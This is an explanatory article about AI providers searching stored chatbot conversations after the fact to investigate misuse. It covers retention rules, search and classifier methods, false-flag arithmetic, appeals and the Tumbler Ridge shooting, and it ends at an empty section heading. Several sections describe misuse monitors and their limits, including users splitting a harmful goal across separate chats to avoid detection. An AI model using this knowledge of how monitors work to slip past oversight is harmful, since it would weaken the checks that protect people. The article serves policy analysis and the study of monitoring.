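# Searching stored AI conversations to investigate serious misuse

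## What is a retrospective search of conversations?

A retrospective search examines conversations between people and an AI model after the company running the model has stored them. For example, if police arrest a man in March for burning down a warehouse, the company whose chatbot he used might see his name in the news, find his account and read what he typed in January. Staff may find questions about accelerants and alarm systems, or only unrelated material such as recipes and a cover letter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which provide ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, all keep at least some conversations long enough for such a search.

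Most checking happens earlier, through live monitoring, which is the automated checking of a conversation while it happens or just after. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists the usual tools: classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories such as threats or harmless talk), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. When one of these tools marks a conversation or an account as possible misuse, the mark is called a flag. A flag can be wrong, and the next step is often human review, in which the provider's staff or contractors read the conversation. In Google's *Abuse monitoring*, for example, authorised employees confirm or correct the software's assessment.

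Human review blurs the line between live monitoring and retrospective search. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), reviewers assess flagged activity along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time, so a reviewer responding to a new flag can end up reading weeks of older chats. The clearer difference is that live monitoring judges a message by what the provider knew at the time, while a retrospective search also uses information learned later, such as news of a fire that changes how the searcher reads an earlier question about alarm systems.

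### Kinds of search

The arson example is a lead-based search, which starts from something already known, such as a name, an account or an incident. OpenAI seems to have run one after the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people on 10 February 2026. The company had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after an automated flag and human review, but had not told the police. OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company discovered a second account after the killer's name became public (O'Leary, 2026). O'Leary did not explain how staff found it, but the order of events fits a search by name.

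In a pattern search, the provider searches many users' stored conversations for a kind of content or behaviour, without starting from a suspect. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes a classifier suited to this, which scores requests and answers in 14 categories of harm and needs little enough computing power to run over large volumes of logs. Reading the arson suspect's chats exposes one person, whom the police already have reason to suspect. A pattern search for questions about accelerants would also bring up chemistry students, crime novelists and people trying to light a barbecue.

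A third approach, between these two, is to follow links from a known bad account to others. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp and ended with the ban of a network of accounts. The network was probably run from in or around Poipet in Cambodia, and its users worked investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams. Accounts can also be linked by how their users work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several clusters of hackers with separate tools, whom investigators judged to be part of one extortion operation because their methods and aims matched. The grounds for suspicion weaken with each step away from the original account, since people who share an internet connection may not be involved in the same crime. Even a correct link can mislead investigators about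 guilt. OpenAI warned that some of the people running the Cambodian scams may themselves be victims of trafficking.

The other intermediate kind of search re-examines old flags under a new standard. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI had looser criteria for a police referral, meaning a provider's own decision to report a user to law enforcement. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. That raised the question of whether other users it had flagged but not reported would also meet the new criteria. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reported that the minister, Evan Solomon, wanted every message flagged in the past year reviewed again. Solomon said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed to review previously flagged cases, according to a Canadian Press story carried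 by CKOM. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* adds that a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this. Because such a review opens only conversations that software has already flagged, it intrudes less than a pattern search but cannot find anything the software missed.

### What a stored conversation contains

The record contains more than the transcript. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) covers the user's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and past transactions. It also covers prompts (what the user types) and uploaded files, images, audio and video, as well as the network (IP) address, time of each request, device type and device identifiers that the user's browser or device sends automatically. Its European policy uses the same categories of account information and user content. The logs that OpenAI keeps to detect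 abuse by developers may also hold classifier outputs, or safety scores, alongside the prompts and answers.

In the arson case, the provider finds the right user by matching the name in the news story to the name on an account, and the prompts show what he asked. A payment card or network address could then lead the provider to a second account under another name.

A stored conversation contains more than the user sees. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of chat histories that participants gave to researchers, describes ChatGPT's export format as a branching tree. If the user asks for a new answer, the file keeps it alongside the old one. If the user edits and resends an earlier message, a new branch starts at that point. The file also records the exact model and the time of each message, and it includes hidden entries, typically system or tool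 messages, that the user never sees but that can influence the reply.

The researchers needed a single thread to analyse, so they followed the branch that the export marked as current, or the deepest branch if none was marked, and left out hidden entries. An investigator who did the same could miss a question that the user typed, reconsidered and rewrote, which might be the most revealing line in the file.

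### What survives when a user deletes a chat

When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from their history at once. The provider normally erases it from its own systems within 30 days, according to both OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. There are exceptions to this, and they matter most to anyone searching later.

| Part of the record | After the user deletes the chat |
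|---|---|
| Chats flagged as breaking the rules | Anthropic may keep them for up to two years |
| Safety scores for those chats | Anthropic may keep them for up to seven years |
| Content or accounts banned for breaking the rules | OpenAI may keep the data to prevent further abuse |
| Files saved separately from the chat | OpenAI keeps them until the user deletes the file as well |
| De-identified copies, cut loose from the account | OpenAI may already hold these, and deletion does not reach them |
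| Payment and transaction records | OpenAI may keep them for accounting and disputes |
| Anything the law requires the provider to keep | OpenAI may keep it for as long as the duty lasts |

If the arson suspect deleted his January chats the same week and no system had flagged them, the provider will probably have no text to read in March, though it may still have his account details. If a system did flag them, the text may well still be there. A search for deleted chats therefore tends to find those the provider had already flagged, which makes it less useful against a careful user whose chats were never flagged.

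De-identified copies of conversations are of little use in a search for a named person, and OpenAI commits not to re-identify such data unless the law requires it. A search for patterns could still include them. ChatGPT's temporary chats don't appear in the user's history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

### Retention windows and zero data retention

A search can go back only as far as the provider's retention window, which is how long the provider keeps a conversation before deleting it. OpenAI keeps its developer abuse logs for 30 days by default, so a prompt from 10 January is gone by 9 February. Google's window for developers is 55 days, so a prompt from the same day lasts until 6 March. OpenAI keeps ordinary ChatGPT conversations until the user deletes them.

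Retention windows differ because providers have different kinds of customers. A consumer deals directly with the provider under its privacy policy and decides when to delete conversations. When a company buys ChatGPT for its staff, the company is the customer. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, qualifying organisations can choose how long OpenAI retains their data, and their contracts govern what OpenAI may do with it. A developer uses an API (application programming interface) to send prompts to the model from the developer's own software. The developer is then the provider's customer, and the provider may not know who is typing. If the arson suspect had used a home-repair app built on an OpenAI model, a search of OpenAI's accounts for his name would most likely have found nothing, and the app's maker would have had to link him to his conversations.

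Developer accounts may also have more than one stored copy of a conversation. OpenAI distinguishes abuse monitoring logs, which it keeps to enforce its rules, from application state, which it keeps so that a feature can work, such as a saved conversation that the software resumes the next day. The two can have different retention periods, and a developer can remove customer content from one while it remains in the other.

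Zero data retention (ZDR) is an arrangement, mainly for business customers, under which the provider does not keep prompts and answers after processing a request. Banks, hospitals and law firms have good reason to want it because they handle confidential information. Live monitoring continues under ZDR. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing safety checks for these customers assess each interaction separately, but some serious risks are visible only across several interactions. Without stored text, the provider cannot go back and examine those interactions together.

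Zero data retention (ZDR) has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner marks as possible child sexual abuse material, whatever the customer's settings, and several developer features store content even for ZDR customers. OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR from a customer on particular models, with written notice, if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then retain suspicious content and have staff read it. A provider can also change the terms for a whole class of customers, so a customer who has ZDR today can't count on having it for the next model. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic required 30 days' retention from businesses that wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, a rule that Anthropic later moved to soften.

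### Who can start a search

The provider often starts a retrospective search itself, after a tip from another company, a news report or an internal flag. The police can also start one with a court order. OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives US authorities the content of conversations, except in emergencies that risk death or serious injury. The request must also identify the account and the period, so the search is necessarily lead-based. A reverse warrant, a court order to identify unknown people from what they typed or where they were, is much closer to a pattern search.

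A party to a lawsuit can also obtain stored conversations, or at least stop a provider from deleting them. In 2025, a court order in the *New York Times*' case against OpenAI required the company to keep consumer chats it would otherwise have deleted, until 26 September. VentureBeat reported on users who were surprised to learn that their deleted and temporary chats still existed. A preservation order keeps material that someone may later ask to search, though the order is not itself a search.

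Employers have the easiest access. OpenAI offers large business customers a compliance service that feeds their staff's ChatGPT logs into tools for gathering legal evidence, preventing data leaks and monitoring security. The service holds its logs for 30 days, but employers can download them continuously and can keep and search their own copies for as long as they like.

### The question

Whether an AI provider should ever search through people's past conversations with its model depends largely on whether such searches find serious misuse that live monitoring missed, without flagging too many harmless people. There is some reason to doubt that they do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that threat activity seldom stays on one platform and sometimes involves more than one AI model. When the activity is spread over several conversations, accounts or companies, a provider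 may hold only a piece that looks harmless.

A search may be illegal even if it works, and the law can also compel a provider to make a search it would rather not make. What the provider told its users also matters, because a company can stay within the law and still read conversations that its users reasonably believed were deleted. Searches can also discourage lawful use. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and failing marriages, and some will stop if they think a stranger may read the conversation or report them. This chilling effect mostly affects people who would never have interested an investigator.

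The answer may differ between kinds of search. Reading an arrested man's chats from January affects few people besides him, and the main doubts are about the law and what he was entitled to expect. Running a classifier over everybody's chats from that month to look for the next arsonist means examining millions of people to find a handful, and even a low error rate could bring a great many of them to a reviewer's attention.

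## How does a search find misuse, and how often is it wrong?

An investigation of stored conversations usually starts with a trigger and a choice of which accounts and dates to search. The investigator then retrieves conversations, looks for linked accounts and passes the results to a reviewer, who helps decide what to do. Mistakes can happen at any step and tend to affect later steps, because a reviewer can judge only the conversations they are shown.

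### The steps of an investigation

In the arson case, news of an arrest prompts the search. A search could also start with a complaint from another user or the provider's own interest in a type of crime. OpenAI wrote in its EU report for 2024 that its investigators proactively look for activity that could help someone defraud or scam others.

The investigator then chooses which accounts and dates to search. For the arson suspect, the obvious choice is the account in his name, from the start of January to the day of the fire. That range is too short if he began planning in November, but if she goes back two years, she will also read about his health and his divorce.

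Retrieval means picking out the conversations that might be relevant to an investigation. Investigators may be able to read two months of one man's chats in full, but for hundreds of accounts, they need software to select which chats to read.

Linking accounts can be very quick. In *WILDVIS*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built a tool for searching public collections of about a million chatbot conversations each. They typed in a phrase from a published study of journalists who used a chatbot to rewrite other people's articles, and the tool returned a single conversation. One click on its hashed IP address (a code that hides the network address but is the same for every chat from it) brought up all 15 conversations in the original study. They also searched for chats containing personal information and the words "Visa Officer". Several came from one address, whose user seemed to work for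 an immigration firm and had typed in clients' sensitive details, so the search exposed people who had never used the chatbot.

OpenAI's human reviewers can dismiss a case, find a rule violation or escalate it for closer review. A small number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation. There, staff assess the risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The criteria are flexible because a person planning violence may never tell ChatGPT the target, means and date.

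The company may do nothing, warn the user, ban all of the user's accounts, or refer the case to the police. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. It is hard to judge accuracy from that total without knowing how many cases staff reviewed and how many referrals proved justified.

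### Ways of finding the conversations

The simplest method is to search for exact words. Deng and colleagues' tool, which used an index built in advance, answered keyword queries in about half a second. A program that read the whole collection for each query took 19 minutes. Keyword search works well when the investigator knows something distinctive, such as the address of the burned warehouse. It fails if the user misspelled the address or wrote in another language.

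Rules based on word patterns catch a wider range of misuse. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) tested rules for detecting attempts to manipulate a model over several messages. In 10,654 conversations, the rules caught 534 of 588 attempts and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations, or 1.2%. The wrong flags came from role-play, creative writing with authority figures, and ordinary talk about what AI can do. For example, a user who tells the model to stay in character as a ship's captain uses much the same words as one trying to talk the model out of its own rules.

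A search by meaning depends less on wording. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and software then ranks the stored texts by closeness to a query. A query about disabling smoke alarms would find a chat about "stopping the thing on the ceiling from beeping", though that chat would probably be harmless. The results also depend on which text the provider embeds. Deng and colleagues embedded only the first message of each conversation, because this gave more intuitive groupings. An investigator using an index like theirs would miss a chat that opened with a recipe and later turned to accelerants.

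A provider can also rerun classifiers on old records, for instance after improving the classifiers. Anthropic's are Claude models, each prompted or specially trained to look for one kind of violation, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Some newer classifiers read a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, instead of the text itself. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a small probe of this kind. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages in hacking-related transcripts, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text, when both were set to flag at most 5% of harmless transcripts in a validation set. They designed the probe for live monitoring, and stored chats contain no activations. But a provider could recompute the activations by running old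 chats through the model a second time, as the researchers did with recorded conversations to train the probe.

All of these methods require the investigator to know roughly what to look for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find patterns nobody had thought to look for. A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries into clusters, and a model writes a title and description for each cluster. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49. When Anthropic uses Clio for general research, it discards clusters that come from only a few accounts and removes any that contain private information. For safety investigations it drops both protections, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

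Clio found a large group of accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but further investigation showed that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. A reviewer reading the chats one at a time would probably have passed them all. The method depends on repetition, so it could find a spam network, but Tamkin and colleagues wrote that it was not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

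Finally, a language model can read each conversation in full and report what the user asked for and why it might matter. Anthropic used Claude in this way to check its classifiers. Claude scored each conversation in a random sample from 1 to 5 for concern, and the researchers compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers had wrongly flagged CVs, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They had also missed many translations of sexually explicit text. The researchers took Claude's scores as correct, so the comparison can't reveal mistakes that Claude and the classifiers share.

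### Requests that share only a purpose

Suppose someone wants to sell fake concert tickets and asks about it in four separate chats, covering the security features of tickets, printing images at home, photos for online listings, and resale sites. This example comes from *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studied how a provider could put such requests back together. An ordinary search by meaning does badly here because the requests have different subjects. It places the printing question next to other people's printing questions, and the resale question next to those of fans with a spare ticket.

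Liao and colleagues retrieve related requests first and classify them afterwards. They trained a small embedding model, MiniLM, on tasks that had already been divided into several requests. Training moved the embeddings of requests from the same task closer together and those from different tasks further apart, regardless of wording. Given a new request, the trained model, IntentAlign-MiniLM, retrieves the nearest stored requests. A second language model then takes the new request and the retrieved ones together, infers the task they most likely serve, and classifies that task as harmful or not.

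The test used 334 tasks that the retriever had not seen in training, half of them harmful. These tasks were divided into 2,005 requests, and each request served once as the starting point for a search. Recall was the share of the other requests from the same task that appeared among the ten nearest requests. The researchers ran the test with the original wording and again after another model had rewritten the requests.

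| Retriever | Recall, original wording | Recall, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM before the extra training | 69.1% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, the best of the larger models | 71.9% | 58.8% |
| IntentAlign-MiniLM | 76.6% | 64.9% |

The extra training helped more than size did, since the Qwen model did worse despite having over 25 times as many parameters. The second stage did better when it was given more of the task. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the system recognised 49.5% of the reworded harmful requests when it retrieved one neighbour and 76.5% when it retrieved five. With five neighbours, about 91% of its harmful verdicts were correct. Because half the tasks in the test were harmful, this means the system wrongly flagged roughly 7% of the harmless requests, which would be far too many across a whole user base.

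Liao and colleagues also hid the test requests among 50,000 real ones from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The top result still belonged to the right task 95.7% of the time, so volume alone had little effect. Closely similar requests, which are common in a real user base, had a larger effect. When they added five of these from other tasks for each starting request, the figure fell to 77.2%. When they added 24 competing tasks as well, the five retrievers in the test found a correct top match for only 51% to 62% of the requests from harmful tasks, compared with 88% to 96% for harmless ones.

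Liao and colleagues warn that the method may also combine a harmless user's unrelated requests into something that appears harmful. For example, a designer who prints tickets for the school play and sells old concert posters online could look like a forger. The researchers present the method as a way to pick out cases for closer examination, and leave the rules and thresholds for acting on them to whoever deploys it. The method also needs the parts of a task to be in the same bank, which they won't be if the user spread them over several providers.

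### The arithmetic of rare crimes

The probability that a flag is correct depends on what share of the people searched are guilty, as well as on how good the test is. In an invented example, 1,000 of 1 billion users are planning serious violence, and a test catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everybody else. It produces 900 true flags and about 1 million false ones, and it misses 100 planners. A reviewer would go through more than 1,100 harmless people for each dangerous one. At ten minutes a case, reviewing every flag would take one person about 90 years of full-time work.

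Suppose the provider uses the same test in a lead-based search of 500 accounts linked to a known attacker, 50 of which are involved. The test yields 45 true flags and, on average, less than one false flag. The false-flag rate would probably be higher in this group, because linked accounts tend to resemble each other. The attacker's friends may share his slang, politics and interest in weapons but not his plans. Even if the false-flag rate rises to 5%, though, two-thirds of the flags are still correct.

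| Invented search | People involved | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion users, 0.1% wrongly flagged | 1,000 | 900 | about 1 million | 0.09% |
| 500 linked accounts, 0.1% wrongly flagged | 50 | 45 | 0.45 | 99% |
| 500 linked accounts, 5% wrongly flagged | 50 | 45 | 22.5 | 67% |
| 500 badly linked accounts, 5% wrongly flagged | 5 | 4.5 | about 25 | 15% |

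The reason is easier to see in odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a person is involved by the catch rate divided by the false-flag rate. Here that is 0.9 divided by 0.001, or 900. In the search of all users, the odds start at about one to a million, and a flag raises them to less than one to a thousand. Among the linked accounts, they start at one to nine, and a flag raises them to 100 to one. With a false-flag rate of 5%, the multiplier falls to 18, and a flag raises the odds for a linked account to two to one.

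The quality of the lead therefore matters more than the accuracy of the test. If the investigator linked the 500 accounts through something weak, such as a shared university network, and only five are involved, about six flags in seven are wrong. Flags from pattern searches are also right much more often when the misuse is common. If a million of the billion users were running scams, almost half of the original test's flags would be right. So an objection to searching everyone for the next mass killer doesn't automatically apply to searching everyone for spam or fraud.

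A provider could try to reduce false flags in the search for violence by running a second test on the flagged conversations. If the second test were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, 810 true flags and about 1,000 false ones would remain, few enough for a team to review. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. If the first classifier wrongly flags a gruesome chapter of a crime novel, the second quite likely will too, and a tired reviewer might make the same mistake.

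### Measured error rates

A false-flag rate of 0.1% is optimistic compared with published tests, where the rate depends heavily on which harmless material researchers choose. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested a classifier called HERALD on seven sets of ordinary prompts and found that it wrongly flagged fewer than 1.5% on average. It flagged none of the mathematics or coding prompts, but it flagged between 3% and 6% of the prompts in Alpaca, depending on the underlying model. Alpaca is a set of everyday instructions, which makes it the closest of the seven to normal chatbot use.

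False alarms are much more common on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, tested two language models as classifiers on 100 harmless prompts from XSTest that were written to look unsafe. A Claude Sonnet model wrongly flagged 16% of them, and GPT-4.1-mini wrongly flagged 45%. Both models rarely missed a harmful prompt, so their errors in this test were mostly false alarms.

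The choice of model can matter even more. *AICompanionBench* (2026) asked language models to judge conversations between people and AI companions. The models wrongly flagged between 3% and 90% of the harmless conversations, with GPT-5.4 at 26% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 9%. A model with a low rate isn't necessarily a good judge, since it may flag almost nothing, harmful or not. But two providers with the same rules could send very different numbers of innocent people's conversations to human review just because they use different models.

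*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of misuse monitors. It built a benchmark from about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of AI agents at work and tested 17 monitor set-ups, allowing each to flag at most 10% of the harmless transcripts. When a user had split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests within a single conversation, most set-ups caught 78% to 96% of cases. With the same underlying model, a monitor that saw only the current message caught 78%, and one that saw the whole conversation so far caught 96%. A retrospective search can also read the whole conversation, so it should have the same advantage.

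The monitors were much worse at identifying when the harm took place. Pramod and colleagues counted a first flag as well timed if it fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. On the divided tasks, even the best set-up's first flag was well timed only about half the time, mostly because monitors flagged too early, often at preparatory steps that caused no harm themselves. Bad timing matters much more in a search for future crimes than in a search for past ones, because a preparatory step may be the only evidence the reviewer has.

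The benchmark also included conversations in which the agent immediately refused the harmful request. Monitors that were supposed to judge the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these on most models. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as mistakes because the agent did nothing wrong. An investigator looking for dangerous people might not count them as mistakes, because asking how to burn down an occupied building is evidence about the person who asked, even if the agent refused.

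Some of these results probably overstate how well the monitors work. A single model wrote all the completions in the benchmark, and Pramod and colleagues caution against treating good scores as evidence that monitors are ready to control real traffic. They also allowed a false-flag rate of 10%, which is common in research but would put 100 million people under suspicion in the invented example.

Data from real use are scarce. The best figures come from American schools, which use software to scan pupils' accounts for signs of violence or self-harm. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reported that one product, Gaggle, sent more than 1,200 alerts to the school district of Lawrence, Kansas, in ten months. Officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, and more than 200 came from homework. This is the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of harmless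 pupils who were flagged, so it should be compared with the last column of the table above. More than one in three flags were right, a far higher share than in the hypothetical search of a billion users, partly because schools look for problems that are much more common than mass murder.

Missed cases are harder to count, because nobody knows about them. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of real mental-health conversations with an AI, had clinicians review a random sample of 600 conversations without knowing what the software had decided. If reviewers find no missed cases in a sample that size, the true rate is below 0.5% with 95% confidence, by a standard rule that divides three by the sample size. That is reassuring for a danger that affects a few people in every hundred, but for one that affects one user in a million, reviewers would have to read about 3 million conversations before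 finding no missed cases would be informative.

### What a wrong flag costs

Searches tend to flag the same kinds of harmless people by mistake. Fiction writers are an obvious example, because they may need to work out a plausible murder for a thriller. At schools in Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle's alerts concerned about 10% of pupils across the district but about one in four at its arts school, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. One pupil there had to see the principal over a short story with a mildly violent scene. Some of the other alerts may have been justified, but it seems unlikely that the arts school's pupils were more than twice as dangerous as pupils across the district.

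Security researchers and the people who work around them use the same words as criminals, and often the same tools. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a recruiter describes losing a ChatGPT account after pasting in the CVs of candidates for jobs testing companies' defences. This is one user's unverified report, but it fits Anthropic's finding that its own classifiers had trouble with both CVs and security questions. Someone banned in this way can lose their working tools and their saved work on the same day.

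A search may expose a journalist's source even if the reviewer clears the journalist. A reporter investigating an extremist group asks many of the questions a recruit would ask, and may paste in notes from an interview with a frightened member. By the time the reviewer works out that this is journalism, they have already read the source's name, and an appeal can't undo that.

A wrong flag can send police to the home of someone in distress. Lurye reported that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under a state law that permits compulsory mental health examinations. Some of those children may have been in real danger, and school officials in Lawrence credit the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. But a lawyer with the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember such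 examinations as traumatic. A person examined because of a misread message may be slower to ask for help again.

The harm from a wrong flag depends largely on how people respond to it. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl whose friends had been teasing her about her complexion replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged it, and the police arrested her the same morning. According to her mother, they strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence, so people had little discretion to consider the context. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the joke as a teachable moment.

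### Appeals

Both OpenAI and Anthropic let users appeal bans. OpenAI takes appeals by email or through its support service and says it will reverse its action if the appeal succeeds. However, it says only that it "may" notify users of the action and its reasons. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* directs banned users to a form they can reach by logging in to the banned account, and warns that replies are taking longer than normal. Banned users can still export data, though Anthropic may restrict what they receive depending on the violation.

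In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about one for every nine or ten appeals, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). In the second half of 2024, it received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans, or about one in 24, according to its *Platform Security* (2025). The increase in the share of successful appeals could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it became more willing to correct them.

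The 42,000 reversals amount to about 0.4% of the bans in the same period, but that is not an error rate. The total includes bans for reasons unrelated to dangerous content, such as opening an account in an unsupported country. No one appealed the bans on more than 96% of the accounts. Many of these accounts probably belonged to spammers who opened new ones, while others may have belonged to innocent people who gave up or moved to another provider.

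Under the EU's Digital Services Act, European users can also, in principle, file an internal complaint and then take the dispute to a certified outside body. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* refers to both options for certain moderation decisions. One certified body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube but no AI chatbot, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). A banned ChatGPT user would have to find another body willing to take the case.

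To appeal, users also have to know that something has happened. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that Anthropic had agreed to notify people when it rejects or downgrades their requests over national security concerns. That helps with live monitoring, but if a reviewer reads someone's old conversations and takes no action, that person has no ban to contest and may never find out about the review. And if the provider has already referred a user to the police, a successful appeal restores the account, but the police still have the user's name.

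## What have real searches found and missed?

The best-documented case is the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, because lawsuits, ministers and journalists have revealed details that a provider would normally keep private. The killer had two ChatGPT accounts, and OpenAI says it knew about only one of them before the attack.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, one of OpenAI's automated systems flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit quoted in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). Human reviewers then banned the account but did not refer it to the police. O'Leary (2026) wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold at the time.

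About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Survivors and families suing OpenAI allege that its investigators recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that executives overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part in the decision and says that the executive whom the plaintiffs blame was not involved.

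Whoever made the decision, software had found the account and people had read it. A pattern search for violent content in July 2025 would have found an account OpenAI already knew about. The mistake with the first account was in the judgement that followed the flag, and a better search would not have changed that.

It is hard to say how bad the judgement was, because nobody outside the company knows how many other accounts it banned for similar talk that year, or how many of those users went on to hurt anyone. If it banned thousands of accounts and only one user became a killer, the reviewers faced the problem of rare crimes described above. A dozen staff debated this account, which suggests that it stood out, but others may have too.

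Van Rootselaar opened a second account after the ban. On 10 February 2026, she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five pupils and a member of staff at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the shooting, as a police spokesman confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI found the second account once Van Rootselaar's name was public, and gave it to the police.

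OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who came back missed the second account for up to eight months, while the search after the shooting found it within 16 days. If the name alone was enough to find the second account, and OpenAI knew the name behind the first, staff could have run the same search in the autumn. An earlier search might have failed, though, if the link depended on something that only emerged after the shooting.

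The second account contained a lot of relevant material. Mark Follman, an editor at the magazine *Mother Jones*, reviewed large parts of both accounts' histories and published his findings in September. He reported finding long fantasies about mass killing, talk of becoming notorious, and uploaded images of graphic violence, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*. The last exchanges, on the day of the attack, were about the timing of earlier school shootings.

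Van Rootselaar had also told ChatGPT what happened to the first account, so a pattern search for users who mention an earlier ban could have found the second one. The search would also have returned many people complaining about bans they thought unfair, such as the recruiter who lost an account over candidates' CVs. But a reviewer could have narrowed the results quickly by checking those accounts for violent content.

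Follman asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged the second account, and the company declined to answer. If they never flagged it, live monitoring missed months of violent material that a retrospective search might have caught. If they did flag it, OpenAI had a second warning before the attack, and more searching would have added little unless staff had also handled the results better.

### The re-examination of old flags

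In a letter to the Canadian government dated 26 February, O'Leary promised that OpenAI would keep improving its criteria for police referrals and set up a direct contact with Canadian police. O'Leary also promised that the company would get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds at which its automated systems flag violent activity.

O'Leary's letter also said that OpenAI had started refining its referral criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so the work began before the shooting. Under the resulting criteria, OpenAI would have referred the June account. If it had adopted them before February and immediately applied them to old bans, the police might have heard about Van Rootselaar in time.

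O'Leary did not say exactly when the new criteria took effect, and nobody knows what the police would have done with a referral. Even so, this is the strongest argument for retrospective search from the Tumbler Ridge case. Revisiting the earlier decision under the new criteria would have taken little work and exposed few additional people's conversations, because staff had already read the accounts in question.

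According to the AI minister, Sam Altman committed OpenAI in a video call on 4 March to reviewing old flags and reporting to the RCMP any cases that met the new standard. The letter did not include this commitment, and OpenAI did not specifically confirm it to BetaKit.

No results of the review appear to be public. OpenAI may have carried it out privately, since a provider has good reason not to announce that it has just reported users to the police. It may instead have reviewed only some of the cases, or none.

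Later disclosures do not settle the matter. OpenAI's total of more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 does not separate old cases from new ones. According to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026), the company has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027. But Rijo notes that the first edition will cover July to December 2026, so it would not include a review that OpenAI completed in the spring.

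Court proceedings may reveal the answer instead. British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company never delivered promised safety reforms, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province's privacy commissioner is also investigating and has ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting. OpenAI has asked the B.C. Supreme Court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

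### The Las Vegas explosion

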